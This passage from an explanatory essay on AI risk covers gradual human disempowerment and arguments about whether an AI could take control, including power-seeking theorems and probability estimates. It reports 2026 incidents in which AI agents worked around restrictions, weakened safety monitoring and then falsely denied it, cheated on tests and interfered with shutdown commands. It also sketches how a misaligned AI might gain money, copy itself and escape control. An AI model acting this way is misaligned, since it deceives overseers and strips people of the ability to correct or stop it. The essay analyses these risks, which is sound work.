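Her main example is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made people distrust almost everything they read. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, governments watch their citizens closely, and household devices are easy to hack. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments that no longer trust one another fail to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

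A bank that slowly loses its low-interest deposits and then fails in a panic is a small-scale example of this pattern. In Kasirzadeh's account, people can also lose control because institutions become fragile, even if no machine gains power. This is better described as loss of control than as takeover.

One objection to Kasirzadeh's argument is that humanity has recovered from the collapse of civilisations before. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted trade and daily life everywhere. That is a good reason to expect trouble to spread, but connections also spread help, as they did when countries shared research and vaccines. She leaves open how much damage would make recovery impossible, so she identifies a type of danger without showing that it is likely.

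### Could people keep control by owning the machines?

The best economic objection to gradual disempowerment is that people would still own the machines. Davidson (2025) points out in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that if wages disappeared and AI systems earned nothing for themselves, all income would go to the people who own capital. Owners could have AI invest for them, so they wouldn't need to understand the new economy to profit from it. Competition wouldn't require anyone to let AI own property either, because an AI system can work just as hard for a human owner.

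McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, considers an economy in which machines do all production and management. He treats its aim as producing the goods people value most, measured by market prices. Such an economy could serve human consumers without employing anyone, but he asks whether it would keep that aim as it changed. A further problem is that prices reflect only the wishes of people who can pay.

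Many people own very little. According to Federal Reserve data, the richest tenth of American households hold nearly nine-tenths of the shares that households own, while the poorest half hold about 1%. Ownership might therefore keep some people in charge but leave most out. Davidson accepts this, and thinks extreme concentration of power among a few people is much more likely than everyone losing power. Most people would then have lost their influence, even though machines had not taken over.

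Millidge (2025), in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, doubts that even large owners would stay in charge. He compares them to Europe's landed aristocrats, who held most of the capital and political power when the Industrial Revolution began and lost their dominance within 200 years. The most valuable capital changed from farmland to factories and railways, and newcomers built much of the new capital. A typical index fund protects against such a change less than it seems to, because it buys large companies already listed on a stock exchange and misses much of the growth of new ones.

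Readers of Millidge's essay objected that the heirs of the nobility are still very rich on average. That is a fair point, but a family can keep its fortune and still lose its power over a country. Another weakness in the comparison is that the aristocrats' rivals could own factories, while AI systems generally cannot own property. Millidge's further prediction that AI systems would build up fortunes therefore depends largely on whether the law changes.

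Some legal scholars want a limited change in the law. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes special companies, called A-corps, so that somebody could be held liable for what AI agents do. It concedes that successful A-corps would accumulate resources, but argues that the profits from automation must go somewhere and that preventing disempowerment is largely a job for politics. Who owns and controls these companies is therefore crucial, since an A-corp with human shareholders would be very different from one that answered to nobody.

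### Who votes for savers?

A share gives its owner a claim on profits and usually a vote on directors, executives' pay and other proposals. Someone who invests through an index fund gets the returns but normally not the vote, because the fund is the legal shareholder and its manager casts the votes. The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst estimated in 2019 that the three largest index fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, cast about a quarter of the votes at S&P 500 companies.

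Fund managers have long relied on proxy advisers, firms that study companies' proposals and recommend how to vote. ISS and Glass Lewis dominate the business. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management arm cut ties with both and turned to an in-house AI system called Proxy IQ, as Torrenzano (2026) reports in *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*. It was the first major manager to do so. Reports of how much money it manages range from $4.5 trillion to more than $7 trillion.

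According to ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform*, JPMorgan planned to use the platform in every part of its voting at American companies. Private Banker International reports that the platform analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and makes recommendations to portfolio managers. So the managers still have the formal right to decide, but the amount of work makes that right hard to use. If each meeting had ten proposals and a manager spent five minutes on each proposal, checking them all would take 2,500 hours, much of it in a few busy weeks of spring.

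A saver is now several steps away from deciding how her fund's shares are voted. She or her employer chooses the fund, the fund's manager controls the votes, and the manager's software recommends how to cast them. She lost her vote when she bought the fund, though, not because of AI, and a human proxy adviser might have written the recommendation last year. The switch to AI matters most if managers' systems use similar models and make the same mistakes, though two proxy advisers with thousands of clients between them already created that danger.

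BlackRock and Vanguard, however, give some savers more control by letting them choose from several voting policies, an arrangement called pass-through voting. Sugue (2026), in *Diligent sees record US director support amid rifts*, reports that growing use of pass-through voting has made votes more varied. In a study of more than 60 investors, votes also matched the recommendations of ISS and Glass Lewis less often than before. Choosing a policy once still gives savers much less control than judging each proposal would.

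*SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Paul Atkins, chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, said in December that investment advisers remain responsible for their votes even when they take a proxy firm's advice. Under new guidance, they may also abstain or use "mirror voting", which copies the proportions in which other shareholders vote. If the holders of 60% of a company's shares used mirror voting, a group with just over 20% would decide every result.

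Many people with a vote don't use it. *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode* (Hunter, 2026) reports that in 2025 about a third of the votes cast at Goldman Sachs opposed $80 million in bonuses for its two top executives, while the holders of about a quarter of the shares didn't vote. The opposing votes also represented about a quarter of all shares, so if everyone who didn't vote had joined the objectors, the result would have been close to a tie. An AI agent informed of its owner's views could vote on her behalf, which might strengthen her influence as long as the agent really followed those views.

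### Is human labour becoming less necessary?

AI's ability to do paid work rose very quickly in 2026. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals who were paid to do them. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. In November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

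An agent that fails more than half the time can still replace a good deal of human work. Suppose a freelancer charges $600 for a project, while an AI attempt costs $20 and checking it costs $100. A client who tries AI first, and hires the freelancer only if it fails, pays on average:

$20 + $100 + (1 − p) × $600

Here p is the chance that the AI's work is good enough. When p is 2.5%, the expected cost of trying AI first is $705, so the client should go straight to the freelancer. When p is 41.3%, the expected cost falls to about $472. Trying AI first starts to save money when p passes 20%, so a moderate improvement in quality can change what clients do quite suddenly. The example assumes the client can recognise bad work, and delays or hidden mistakes would raise the threshold.

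The index covers separate projects that someone can deliver online. It doesn't test whether AI can care for a patient or keep a client's trust for ten years. It also measures what AI can do, which can be far more than what employers use it for.

Evidence from the job market is harder to interpret. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that America had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, Axios reported. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

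The report lists AI as a possible cause, but the fall began only five months after ChatGPT came out, when AI agents could do very little office work. Interest rates had also risen sharply, and many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. The 1.5 million figure is measured against a trend that might not have continued anyway. AI could still explain part of the recent gap, and gradual replacement would probably start with companies hiring fewer beginners, because that is easier than dismissing staff.

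### Would people still have jobs?

Many economists would answer that people can find work even if AI is better at everything. They appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that everyone gains when each specialises in whatever they give up least to do. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because an hour she spent typing would be an hour away from surgery. Similarly, if computing power is scarce, it makes sense to save it for the most valuable work and leave the rest to people.

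This is a good argument that jobs would exist, but it doesn't guarantee good wages. An employer won't pay a person more than it would cost to have AI do the same work:

Highest hourly wage = r × k

Here r is the price of an hour of computing, and k is the hours of computing that replace an hour of the person's work. If computing costs $60 an hour and half an hour of it replaces an hour of a bookkeeper's work, an employer might pay her up to $30 an hour. If new chips cut the price of computing to $2 an hour, she can earn at most $1 an hour from that work.

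Cheap AI would also make many goods cheaper, and customers may still prefer human nurses, priests and footballers. But in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo finds that labour's share of national income approaches zero as computing power grows, even if some people keep working. People could then have jobs without the bargaining power that work gives them today.

### Would people resist?

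In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences criticises gradual scenarios for leaving out people who fight back. He notes that the feedback loops described by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues all make the problem worse. In real societies, job losses also lead to strikes, protests and new laws. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI.

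Jedlička adds that expectations can change the future, much as a rumour can ruin a sound bank. If enough people believe that AI is about to take over, they may stop it. He calls this kind of break a "social singularity". He also expects Europe's labour protections and the Chinese Communist Party's control of the economy to shape AI in different ways, which makes a single worldwide decline unlikely.

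American banks quickly blocked outside AI agents in October 2026. This supports him to some extent, because it shows that powerful institutions can react fast when AI threatens their income.

But the machine-breakers lost, and later workers won shorter hours and better pay largely because factories could not run without them. Hollywood's writers likewise had leverage because the studios needed scripts. If AI can do the work, strikes lose much of their force, so people may be best able to resist while the danger still looks small.

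People may also not want to resist. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a scenario in which automation makes houses and food cheaper, displaced workers get generous payments, and countries that try to limit AI lose trade to those that don't. Jedlička makes a good case that the decline would not be smooth, but a weaker one that people would win. He acknowledges that a failed revolt can strengthen those already in power.

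Davidson is optimistic for a different reason. He argues that a slow problem gives people time to understand and fix it, with help from AI. He also doubts that the leaders of a few countries and companies would compete so fiercely that they all lost power, because truthful AI advisers could warn them. These arguments are persuasive if AI reliably does what people want, but less so if the advisers are subtly misaligned or the people who have to respond have already lost most of their influence.

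### Could governments share the gains?

Governments could tax AI companies and give people the money. Davidson suggests that even if AI systems earned wages, a tax of more than 50% could return much of that income to people. *Position* (2026) argues for taxing AI use soon, before governments lose their reasons to look after citizens. It compares the danger to the situation in countries whose governments live on oil money and depend little on their people's taxes.

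The comparison with oil-rich states is useful but easy to overstate. The paper says that most people in Saudi Arabia, Oman and Venezuela live in abject poverty, which is wrong about at least the first two. Saudi Arabia's government shares a lot of its oil wealth with citizens but gives them little political power, so it is a better example of relative than of absolute disempowerment. Norway was a strong democracy before it found its large oil reserves, and it has remained one. This suggests that countries should secure people's political rights before AI becomes their main source of revenue.

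Alaska has made such payments to its residents since 1982, as a yearly dividend from its oil fund. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend roughly in half, and the state's highest court upheld the cut. Residents had an income from shared wealth but no secure right to it. They could still vote, though, and the dividend became a central issue in the next election for governor.

Pensioners are perhaps the best evidence against the idea that governments look after only those whose work they need. Most have stopped working, yet many democracies spend more on them than on any other group, because they vote. But younger people support pensions partly because they have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. Those motives might have no equivalent in an AI-run economy.

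### What would count as evidence?

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy, the number of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much it spends without supervision. Greater use of AI would not confirm that people are losing control, since people can delegate a task and keep the power to take it back. Evidence about whether people can still change the results would be more telling. A thriving economy would not refute the thesis, because the economy is expected to thrive under relative disempowerment.

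| What to watch | Evidence for gradual disempowerment | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Labour's share of national income falls for many years as AI spreads | The share holds steady even though AI does much more work |
| White-collar hiring | The gap grows fastest in jobs that AI does well | The gap closes when interest rates fall, or is just as large in jobs AI does badly |
| Shareholder votes | Managers almost never overrule AI, and different firms' systems vote alike | Managers often overrule it, and more savers direct their own votes |
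| Public money | Governments rely on taxes from AI and ignore voters more often | Governments rely on those taxes but voters still get policies changed |
| Limits on AI | Countries abandon limits because rivals ignore them | Limits last, and other countries copy them |
| Going back | Organisations keep a failing AI system because nobody can do the work without it | They replace it or return the work to people |

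The last row is the most direct test, and organisations could run it on purpose. A fund manager could have its staff handle a sample of shareholder votes without AI each year, and a bank could practise running its payments by hand. If the staff did worse every year, the organisation would learn that it was losing the ability to take the work back while it still had time to train people.

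## Could an AI take control against people's wishes?

An AI could take control if it became capable enough, pursued something its makers hadn't intended, and got a chance to do something people could not reverse. By late 2026, no published case showed an AI system carrying out a plan to take power. But AI agents had repeatedly broken rules to finish their tasks, and the tasks they could complete were getting longer very quickly.

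### The argument

Gradual disempowerment needs no machine that opposes people. The argument for a seizure of power does, and it has five premises:

1. *Capability.* AI becomes better than people at work that brings power, such as research, hacking, persuasion and strategy.
2. *Planning.* It acts over long periods, using an accurate picture of the world.
3. *Unintended goals.* Training gives it goals its makers did not want.
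4. *Usefulness of power.* Money, computers and freedom from interference would help it reach those goals.
5. *Opportunity.* It gets a chance to take power that people cannot reverse.

Suppose a company trains an AI system to run an investment fund and rewards it whenever the fund's reported value rises. The system might come to pursue a higher reported value instead of the clients' wealth. Falsifying the accounts and keeping auditors away would then serve that goal. If the system copied itself onto computers outside the company's reach, the company could no longer stop it by switching off the original.

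*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) gives two practical reasons to expect AI systems that pursue goals. Such systems are worth money, and training may produce them even if nobody intends it. Companies now sell AI agents to the public, which largely confirms the first reason.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith explains in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) why an AI taking control would differ from an ordinary industrial accident. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. A capable AI system with the wrong goals might try to stop people from repairing the damage.

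### Why power helps with many goals

Steven Pinker doubted that a designed machine would share people's evolved drive to dominate. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro suggested in 2008 that a machine could seek control without such a drive, and Nick Bostrom developed the idea. Bostrom thinks a very intelligent system could have almost any final goal, but whatever the goal, it would be more likely to reach it if it stayed switched on, kept the same goal, improved itself and acquired resources. He calls this instrumental convergence. Even a machine whose only goal was to calculate the digits of π would benefit from more computers, and people might get in its way.

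Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this idea into mathematics. They consider an agent that moves between a limited number of situations, or states, and collects a reward in each. A state gives the agent power if it could do well from there under many different sets of rewards:

Power of a state = (1 − γ) ÷ γ × average of (V − R)

V is the highest total reward the agent can collect starting from that state, and R is the reward for being in that state. γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards, and the fraction rescales the result. If each state's reward is a random number from 0 to 1, an agent stuck in a single state has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose freely between two states has a power of 2/3, and one that can choose freely among nine has 9/10.

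The theorem relies on swapping rewards. Suppose a patient agent can end up in any of ten states, one of which is being switched off. If a set of rewards makes "off" the best state, swapping its reward with that of any of the other nine states makes staying on best. For every arrangement of the rewards that favours shutdown, nine favour something else, so most possible goals give the agent a reason to avoid shutdown.

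Turner and colleagues proved this for agents that always make the best possible choice in a simplified world they can fully observe. They only conjectured that such agents would also gather resources at other agents' expense. Real AI systems rarely choose perfectly, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, extended the proven result to many agents that choose imperfectly.

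The bigger gap is that neither paper shows which goals training will produce. Most possible goals may favour staying switched on, but developers don't pick goals at random. In practice, neural networks trained on about a thousand addition problems learn to add, though similar counting would predict that they must fail at new problems, because nearly all the functions that fit their examples get new problems wrong. Turner himself has since rejected this kind of counting as evidence about trained AI.

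### Would an AI want that much power?

An agent may not pursue power even when power would be useful to it. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that being a billionaire would help him reach his goals, yet he is very unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, a machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop and improve its own mind.

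Gallow then grants Bostrom's side the generous assumption that an AI's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and works out what a rational agent would do. He finds that the agent would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, and give it more choices later. He finds no general tendency to seek survival or resources. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the tendency to preserve desires, arguing that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

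Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, adds that takeover requires an extreme degree of power-seeking. He writes that money would help him with many things, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument that AI systems would take over has to show that they would want power so much that they would disempower humanity to get it, and he thinks the theorems fall far short of showing this.

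His best example is a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single "off" state with a large cluster of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and can never leave. Because Dreamland contains so many states, the theorem predicts that most agents will go there and stay. If a clever agent would see that Dreamland amounts to being switched off, then counting states is a poor guide to what it will do. If the agent would not see this, people have an easy way to make it harmless.

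A commenter in the online discussion *What is the basis for a belief in power-seeking?* replies that people expected objects to fall long before anyone had a theory of gravity. In the commenter's view, more resources plainly help agents succeed, so anyone who thinks AI will not seek them should bear the burden of proof. This reply is too hasty, because Gallow and Thorstad accept that resources help but deny that an agent will therefore do whatever it takes to get them.

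A better reply is that training doesn't select desires at random, which weakens both Gallow's and Turner's results. Companies train AI agents intensively to finish hard tasks, which could make the agents value success too highly. Thorstad is right that current models can reproduce human moral judgements, but a model that can identify an action as wrong may still take it. The theorems therefore add little to the case that an AI could take control, and evidence about how trained systems behave matters much more.

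### Carlsmith's estimate

In 2021, Carlsmith tried to calculate how likely the danger was. He split the argument into six premises, estimated the chance that each would come true by 2070 if the earlier ones did, and multiplied those chances.

| Premise | His estimate | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that can plan, understands power and beats the best people at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
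| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

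Carlsmith gave the second premise only 80% because collections of specialised tools might do the work without any system that plans. On the third, he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release, unless the systems deceived their testers. On the fifth, he noted that $1 trillion of damage is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, which is very far from ending human power.

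The estimate multiplies the probabilities of the premises, so doubling any one of them doubles the result. Raising the third from 40% to 80% gives about 10%, and lowering it to 10% gives 1.3%. Raising the last premise to 100% only moves the result from 5.1% to 5.4%. Someone who thinks the progress of 2026 has settled the first two premises would set both to 100% and, with the others unchanged, get 9.9%.

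In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He had always described the estimate as unstable, and it ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he used low and high guesses for every premise. He also noted that most of the people he discusses the risk with are already worried about it, which may bias him.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, thinks that estimates of this kind tend to come out too low, an error he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any single step a very high probability, so each extra step drags the answer down. They also forget how much the earlier steps should change their minds. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is hard to control, in which case three further steps each have an 80% chance, and a 50% chance that it is easy, in which case each has 10%. Each step has an average chance of 45%, and multiplying the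 averages gives:

0.45³ ≈ 9%

But the steps succeed or fail together, so the correct answer is:

0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ ≈ 26%

Carlsmith knew of this objection and tried a version with only three premises, which also gave about 5%. This is a limited check, because he already knew the first answer. He also warned that a shorter argument can hide necessary steps.

### The case for near-certain disaster

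Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue for far higher odds in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They hold that building a superintelligent AI with methods like today's would cause human extinction. Two years earlier, in a passage Gallow quotes, Yudkowsky had called this "the obvious thing that would happen".

They start from the fact that developers train AI systems without designing what the systems want. Evolution shaped people to eat energy-rich food, and people went on to invent sweeteners that contain no energy. Training an AI to be helpful could likewise produce desires that match helpfulness during training but differ from it later. They add that engineers normally learn from failures, but nobody would survive a failure with a superintelligence to learn from it. They think people would certainly lose the conflict, even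 if nobody can say how, just as a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without predicting the moves.

They would give nearly all of Carlsmith's premises a probability close to 100% once superintelligence exists. Giving each of his last five premises 95% produces a 77% chance of catastrophe.

The point about failure is the strongest, because tests on a system too weak to take over cannot fully establish how a stronger one will behave when it has a real chance. The evolutionary comparison is weaker, because nothing supervised evolution, whereas developers can examine an AI system during training, test it and retrain it. Carlsmith makes a similar point about chimpanzees, who did nothing to steer the evolution of humans. The chess comparison assumes a very large gap in ability, so it is little help in judging systems only somewhat better than people, or several rival systems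 that can expose one another. Yudkowsky and Soares give good reasons to think that disaster is possible, but being unable to rule it out does not make it nearly certain.

### How could an AI get money?

Money is useful for almost any goal, so a power-seeking AI would have an obvious reason to want it. An AI could earn money, steal it or direct other people's money.

Plenty of freelance work takes place entirely online, and clients often never meet the person they hire. Suppose each copy of an AI agent earns $150 a month and costs $100 a month to run, and spends everything it earns on running more copies. After two years, one copy becomes:

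(150 ÷ 100)²⁴ ≈ 17,000 copies

This growth has two limits. The agent needs its own copy of the model. The most capable models run on their makers' computers, but anyone can download the somewhat weaker "open-weight" ones. Pay would also fall as other AI systems offered the same work, and growth would stop once a copy earned only the $100 it costs to run. Trading looks no more promising, because AI models did badly in the trials with real money.

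Theft could bring an AI much more money than freelance work. Hackers stole billions of dollars from Binance in October 2026, and an AI that could do this alone would not need to spend years freelancing.

Keeping the money is harder. Banks have to identify their customers, and the law generally treats software as property, so whatever an AI earns belongs to a person or company. Cryptocurrency is easier to hold, since anybody with the secret key to a digital wallet can spend from it. In 2024 enthusiasts sent tokens to a wallet linked to a chatbot called Truth Terminal, and the tokens were soon worth more than $1 million, though the chatbot's human creator controlled the wallet. But most cryptocurrency payments are publicly visible, and the exchanges that turn large sums into ordinary money usually check their customers' identities. An AI could pay a person to pose as the owner, but that person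 might keep the money or go to the police.

A misaligned AI would probably find it easiest to misuse money that people had already asked it to manage. If a pension company let an agent move billions without approval, the agent could do enormous damage without owning any of the money. The money would still legally belong to its owners, but a court might take months to get it back. According to *Governing AI Agents*, which uses retail banking as its case study, there is no agreement yet on how much access agents should have.

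The fear of revolt and the fear of dependence are connected, because each sensible decision to give agents more authority also increases what a bad agent could seize. Money alone would not give an AI control of a country, because governments can freeze accounts and arrest the people who carry out the AI's orders. It would also need the loyalty of many people, or machines that could replace them.

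### How capable are AI agents?

To take power, an AI would have to work competently for long stretches, so the length of the tasks it can finish is relevant evidence. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures this with "time horizons". It has skilled people complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. A model's time horizon is how long people need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

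In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. If that continued for another year, the figure would be:

27 × 2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 270 hours

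That is nearly seven working weeks. Trends like this may not continue, and the exact figures are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), found that changing how the analysis handles human completion times altered the doubling time by less than 10%. But a plausible error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon estimated at 27 hours could really be 12 or 62.

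Models do worse at work that calls for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A takeover would involve a lot of judgement and few tasks whose answers can be checked against a key.

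Everyday work also looks harder for AI agents than the tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) takes estimates of the length of tasks agents can complete, based on METR's chart, and compares them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times what agents could manage at OpenAI and 41 times what they could manage at Google.

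A success rate of 50% is far too low for many purposes. METR (2026) cautions that some jobs are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. Suppose that taking power required ten difficult stages in a row, each with a 50% chance of success. An AI would complete all ten about once in 1,000 attempts. But if it could try each stage three times without anyone noticing, its chance of completing the whole plan would rise to:

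(1 − 0.5³)¹⁰ ≈ 26%

Noticing the first failure is therefore extremely valuable, and the record on that is mixed.

### Agents that broke the rules

Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June. In one case, an agent breached an Australian government portal for health data in June, and the government did not hear about it until September. OpenAI confirmed another incident, in which a swarm of agents targeted a wiki, only after Reuters had reported it (Fortune, 2026). The company classed this as misalignment and said the industry has no standard for disclosing such events.

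Some of OpenAI's agents also cheated on tests, including, according to Shepparton News, tests that had nothing to do with hacking. Cheating on a hacking test is not very surprising, because the test rewards getting past barriers. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI agents' motives, compared the wider cheating to a pupil who cheats in every class instead of only in computing.

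On 20 October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing it. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence, but that the company had no satisfying explanation.

Anthropic published a similar report that month. During tests and internal use, its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. One model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the company took two months to find and report it. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal tests.

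Human error caused some of the worst incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes tests in which Anthropic's models attacked real systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. A model that mistook a real system for a practice target and attacked it was following its instructions.

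Counts of incidents are a poor guide to how often agents misbehave. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, documented 19 actions in which two models tried to compromise real people and organisations during tests in July. These are separate from OpenAI's 19 cases. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that one model accounted for 17 of the institute's 19, and that all 19 came from "a few connected behaviors".

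These cases show that AI agents don't reliably obey, but not that they plan to take power. An agent with such a plan would presumably gather more money, access or computing power than its task required, keep them after the task ended, and pursue the same aim across unrelated jobs. In most of the published cases, the agent broke a rule to finish the job it had been given. Anthropic reached a similar view of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, finding no "dangerous coherent goals" but a willingness to misbehave to complete difficult tasks.

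The list of incidents is only partly reassuring. A system that hid its plans well would not appear on it, so the list is much better evidence against clumsy plots than against careful ones. In some of Anthropic's test scenarios, models have also acted on motives of their own, for example by protecting another model.

The other reason is that a takeover might not require any special desire for power. An agent that treats restrictions as obstacles to its task could treat an off-switch the same way. This habit leads to cheating on a test in a two-hour coding job, but it could lead to something far worse in a much more capable agent with a ten-year goal. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found no public examples of AI systems seeking power in a misaligned way. The incidents of 2026 aren't clear examples either, but they make the early steps of the argument easier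 to believe.

Companies have generally assessed the risk from their models as low. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded for Anthropic that its summer 2025 models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of contributing to a later catastrophe through misaligned actions. That judgement covered models with time horizons of a few hours at most.

### Would an AI resist being switched off?

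Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, has long argued that an AI would not take control against people's wishes. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made much the same argument as Pinker and extended it to the will to survive. They argued that intelligence does not bring these drives with it and that nobody has to build them into a machine.

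Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied that a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to stay on even without a survival instinct, since it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off. LeCun answered that the robot no longer has this reason once it has delivered the coffee, and people can then switch it off.

LeCun's answer works well for short errands but less well for an agent with a standing goal, such as keeping a household's bills as low as possible, because that job never ends. In 2025 Palisade Research found that some OpenAI models interfered with a shutdown command so that they could finish a set of maths problems. They did so much less often when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. This fits Russell's explanation better than a survival instinct, and it suggests that clear instructions help a good deal. But an instruction that usually works is a weak safeguard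 when a single failure could cause serious harm.

LeCun may still be right that developers can build machines that accept correction. Russell's example shows only that they have to do it deliberately, and the incidents of 2026 show that they hadn't fully succeeded.

### Is AI a normal technology?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world while remaining tools under human control. They reject the picture of AI as a rival species. They expect its largest effects to arrive slowly, because companies need time to turn a new method into a useful product, and people need even longer to reorganise their work around it.

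*AI as Normal Technology* also separates capability from power. It argues that people became powerful more through tools and institutions than through raw intelligence, so a very clever system with few permissions has little power. According to one summary, the essay proposes many ways to limit an AI system's power, including audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and "least privilege", which means giving a system only the access its task requires. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, notes that the essay predicts controlling AI will make up a growing share of people's jobs.

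The evidence from 2026 is mixed for those who see AI as an ordinary tool. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's help with research caused most of the speed-up. That is hard to reconcile with the ordinary-tool view, since electricity did not help people improve electrical technology nearly this fast. Adoption looks more as they predicted. American banks, for example, shut outside agents out of customers' accounts within weeks, however capable the agents were.

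Narayanan and Kapoor had warned against judging their thesis by a single model. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they told readers who had come to accept it after the disappointing release of GPT-5 that they might not have understood it. By the same reasoning, a few impressive models would not refute it. Their later work focuses on reliability. In February 2026, they and others proposed measuring the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026). The incidents that summer support them on this point.

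Those incidents do more to weaken their distinction between capability and power. The distinction holds only while permissions limit what a system can do, and a system good enough at hacking or persuasion can obtain access that nobody gave it, as several agents did in 2026. The people meant to be in control also accidentally connected a test to the internet, and companies already leave much of the routine checking of agents to other programs.

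These objections weaken their forecast more than their practical advice. Least privilege limits the damage whether an agent misunderstands its task, a criminal has hijacked it, or it wants power for itself. A fund's agent that cannot move money without a second person's approval is much less dangerous than one that can, whatever its goals are.

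## How likely do experts and the public think a takeover is?

AI researchers who answer surveys typically put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity or leave it permanently powerless at 5% or 10%, depending on how the question is worded. Superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records of predicting world events, have given much lower figures, and some AI safety researchers have given much higher ones. Most Americans say they are worried, but pollsters rarely ask them for a probability.

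Surveys seldom ask about a takeover on its own. They ask about four related things, which are easy to confuse:

- *Extinction.* Everybody dies. AI could cause this without taking over, for example if terrorists used it to design a virus.
- *Lasting loss of control.* People survive, perhaps in comfort as Butler imagined, but cannot get their power back.
- *The arrival of very capable AI.* Machines outperform people at most work, but people may still be in charge of them.
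- *General worry.* Someone can worry a lot about a disaster they think unlikely, or worry about AI only because of their job.

### What AI researchers said in 2023

The best-known figures come from Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In autumn 2023 they surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals, about 15% of those they contacted. They asked some respondents for the probability that one of three things would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and each of these respondents saw only one version of the question.

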